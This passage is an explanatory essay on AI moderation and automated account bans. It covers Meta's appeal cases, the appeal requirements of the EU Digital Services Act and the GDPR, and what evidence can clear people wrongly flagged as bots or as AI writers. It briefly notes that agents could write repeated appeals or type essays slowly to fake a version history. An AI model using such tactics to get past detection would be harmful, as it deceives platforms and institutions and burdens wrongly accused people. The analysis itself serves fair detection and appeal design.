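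Persistence also matters, as it did for the X users who needed about five appeals. Several users advise waiting 48 hours between attempts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If each appeal had an independent 30% chance of success, five appeals would give a user an 83% chance of getting the account back. The operator of an AI agent can have the agent write the appeals, so a system that rewards persistence may favour operators over wrongly flagged humans.

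To measure wrongful bans, a platform would need to have careful reviewers who can't see the original verdict re-examine a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed.

### Meta's bans and automated appeals

In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle the appeals. That month, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review.

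*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells this and other cases from a New York Times investigation. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. None of the cases involves a ban for being an AI agent, but someone banned as a bot would face the same problem if software also decided the appeal.

In its defence, Meta says that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. These percentages don't show whether fewer innocent people lose their accounts. If "mistakes" include missed violations, wrongful bans could have risen. Suppose staff caught 800 of 1,000 violations and wrongly banned 100 people, making 300 mistakes in total. A tool that caught 880 violations would miss 120. If it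 made 13% fewer mistakes in total, or 261, it would wrongly ban 141 people. Meta could rule this out by publishing the figures for missed violations and wrongful bans separately.

An automated appeal can help if it uses new evidence or a model that makes different errors. If it runs a similar model on the same data, it will mostly repeat the first decision, for the same reason that a second text classifier does.

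Genuine evidence does not always address the accusation. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents, which could show who she was but not who had controlled the accounts. Constantin reports that nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

Some of Meta's procedures include human review. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* says a case may go to manual review if the software cannot match a user's selfie or ID to their profile photos, or if the user declines face recognition. This wording does not specify how often that happens. PPC Land reported on a Reddit user who said Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated. She said that sending videos of herself did not restore the account and that she found no way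 to appeal to a person.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users at least six months to challenge a suspension free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21, although its decision does not bind the platform. If no person took part in deciding the Hansons' appeal, the decision would be hard to reconcile with Article 20. Telling them that no further review was possible also seems inconsistent with Article 21.

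The Act exempts small companies from its appeal rules. The rules cover restrictions that a platform imposes because of information a user provided, such as a post, so a ban based on mouse movements might fall outside them. A request for a selfie probably does too, at least until the platform restricts a user's account for ignoring it.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. To judge bot detection, outsiders would need its false positive rate and the shares of people and of agents that pass the second check. An overall error rate would reveal little about these figures.

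The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to universities and employers as well as platforms. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. An expulsion would clearly count as significant, losing a business account plausibly would, and a two-minute selfie check probably would not.

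Having an employee sign off on the score may not exempt an institution from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a text classifier's score could be an automated decision if a university almost always follows it. As in the mammography experiment, the problem is that a reviewer who always agrees with the machine corrects none of its mistakes.

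### What evidence can clear a person?

The best evidence is something a human would usually have and an AI user would usually lack. For an essay, this might be drafts, handwritten notes or a version history that shows how the text grew. A conversation about the essay can also help, although a student who understands the subject may still have had AI write the text.

A version history is useful but not conclusive evidence that a student wrote an essay. An agent that controls a browser can type an essay into a document over several hours, making corrections as it goes. Take the 90 AI-written and 99 human essays that the classifier flagged in the earlier example. Suppose 80% of the honest students have a full version history and 10% of the others can fake one. If the university clears everyone with a history, it clears 79 honest students and nine who used AI. Among the 101 students without a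 history, the chance of AI use rises from 48% to 80%, but punishing all of them would still punish 20 honest students.

Some honest people are much more likely to be in that position, including students who write by hand and type up the result, draft in one program and paste into another, or use a shared computer that doesn't save their files. Survey workers and people who post short comments have almost nothing to show. Fast writers who finish in one sitting leave a short record that resembles that of pasted text.

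A long account history from before AI agents existed is good evidence that a person created the account, though not that the same person still runs it. New users have no such history. They may also lack the equipment for a check. Google's selfie video, for example, requires a phone or tablet with a camera (Google, *Take, manage & use a selfie video*). A selfie also can't show who wrote a post, so a Reddit community that bans AI-written text would need other evidence to clear someone accused of posting it.

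Institutions can make innocence easier to prove by saying in advance what evidence they will accept. If a university announces before the first assignment that it may ask for drafts, students can keep them, and the university can offer a conversation to those who have none. Reddit encourages people who run permitted automation to use a separate account for it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). A moderator who runs a script from a separate account keeps its activity out of their personal history, where it might lead a detector to flag them as a bot.
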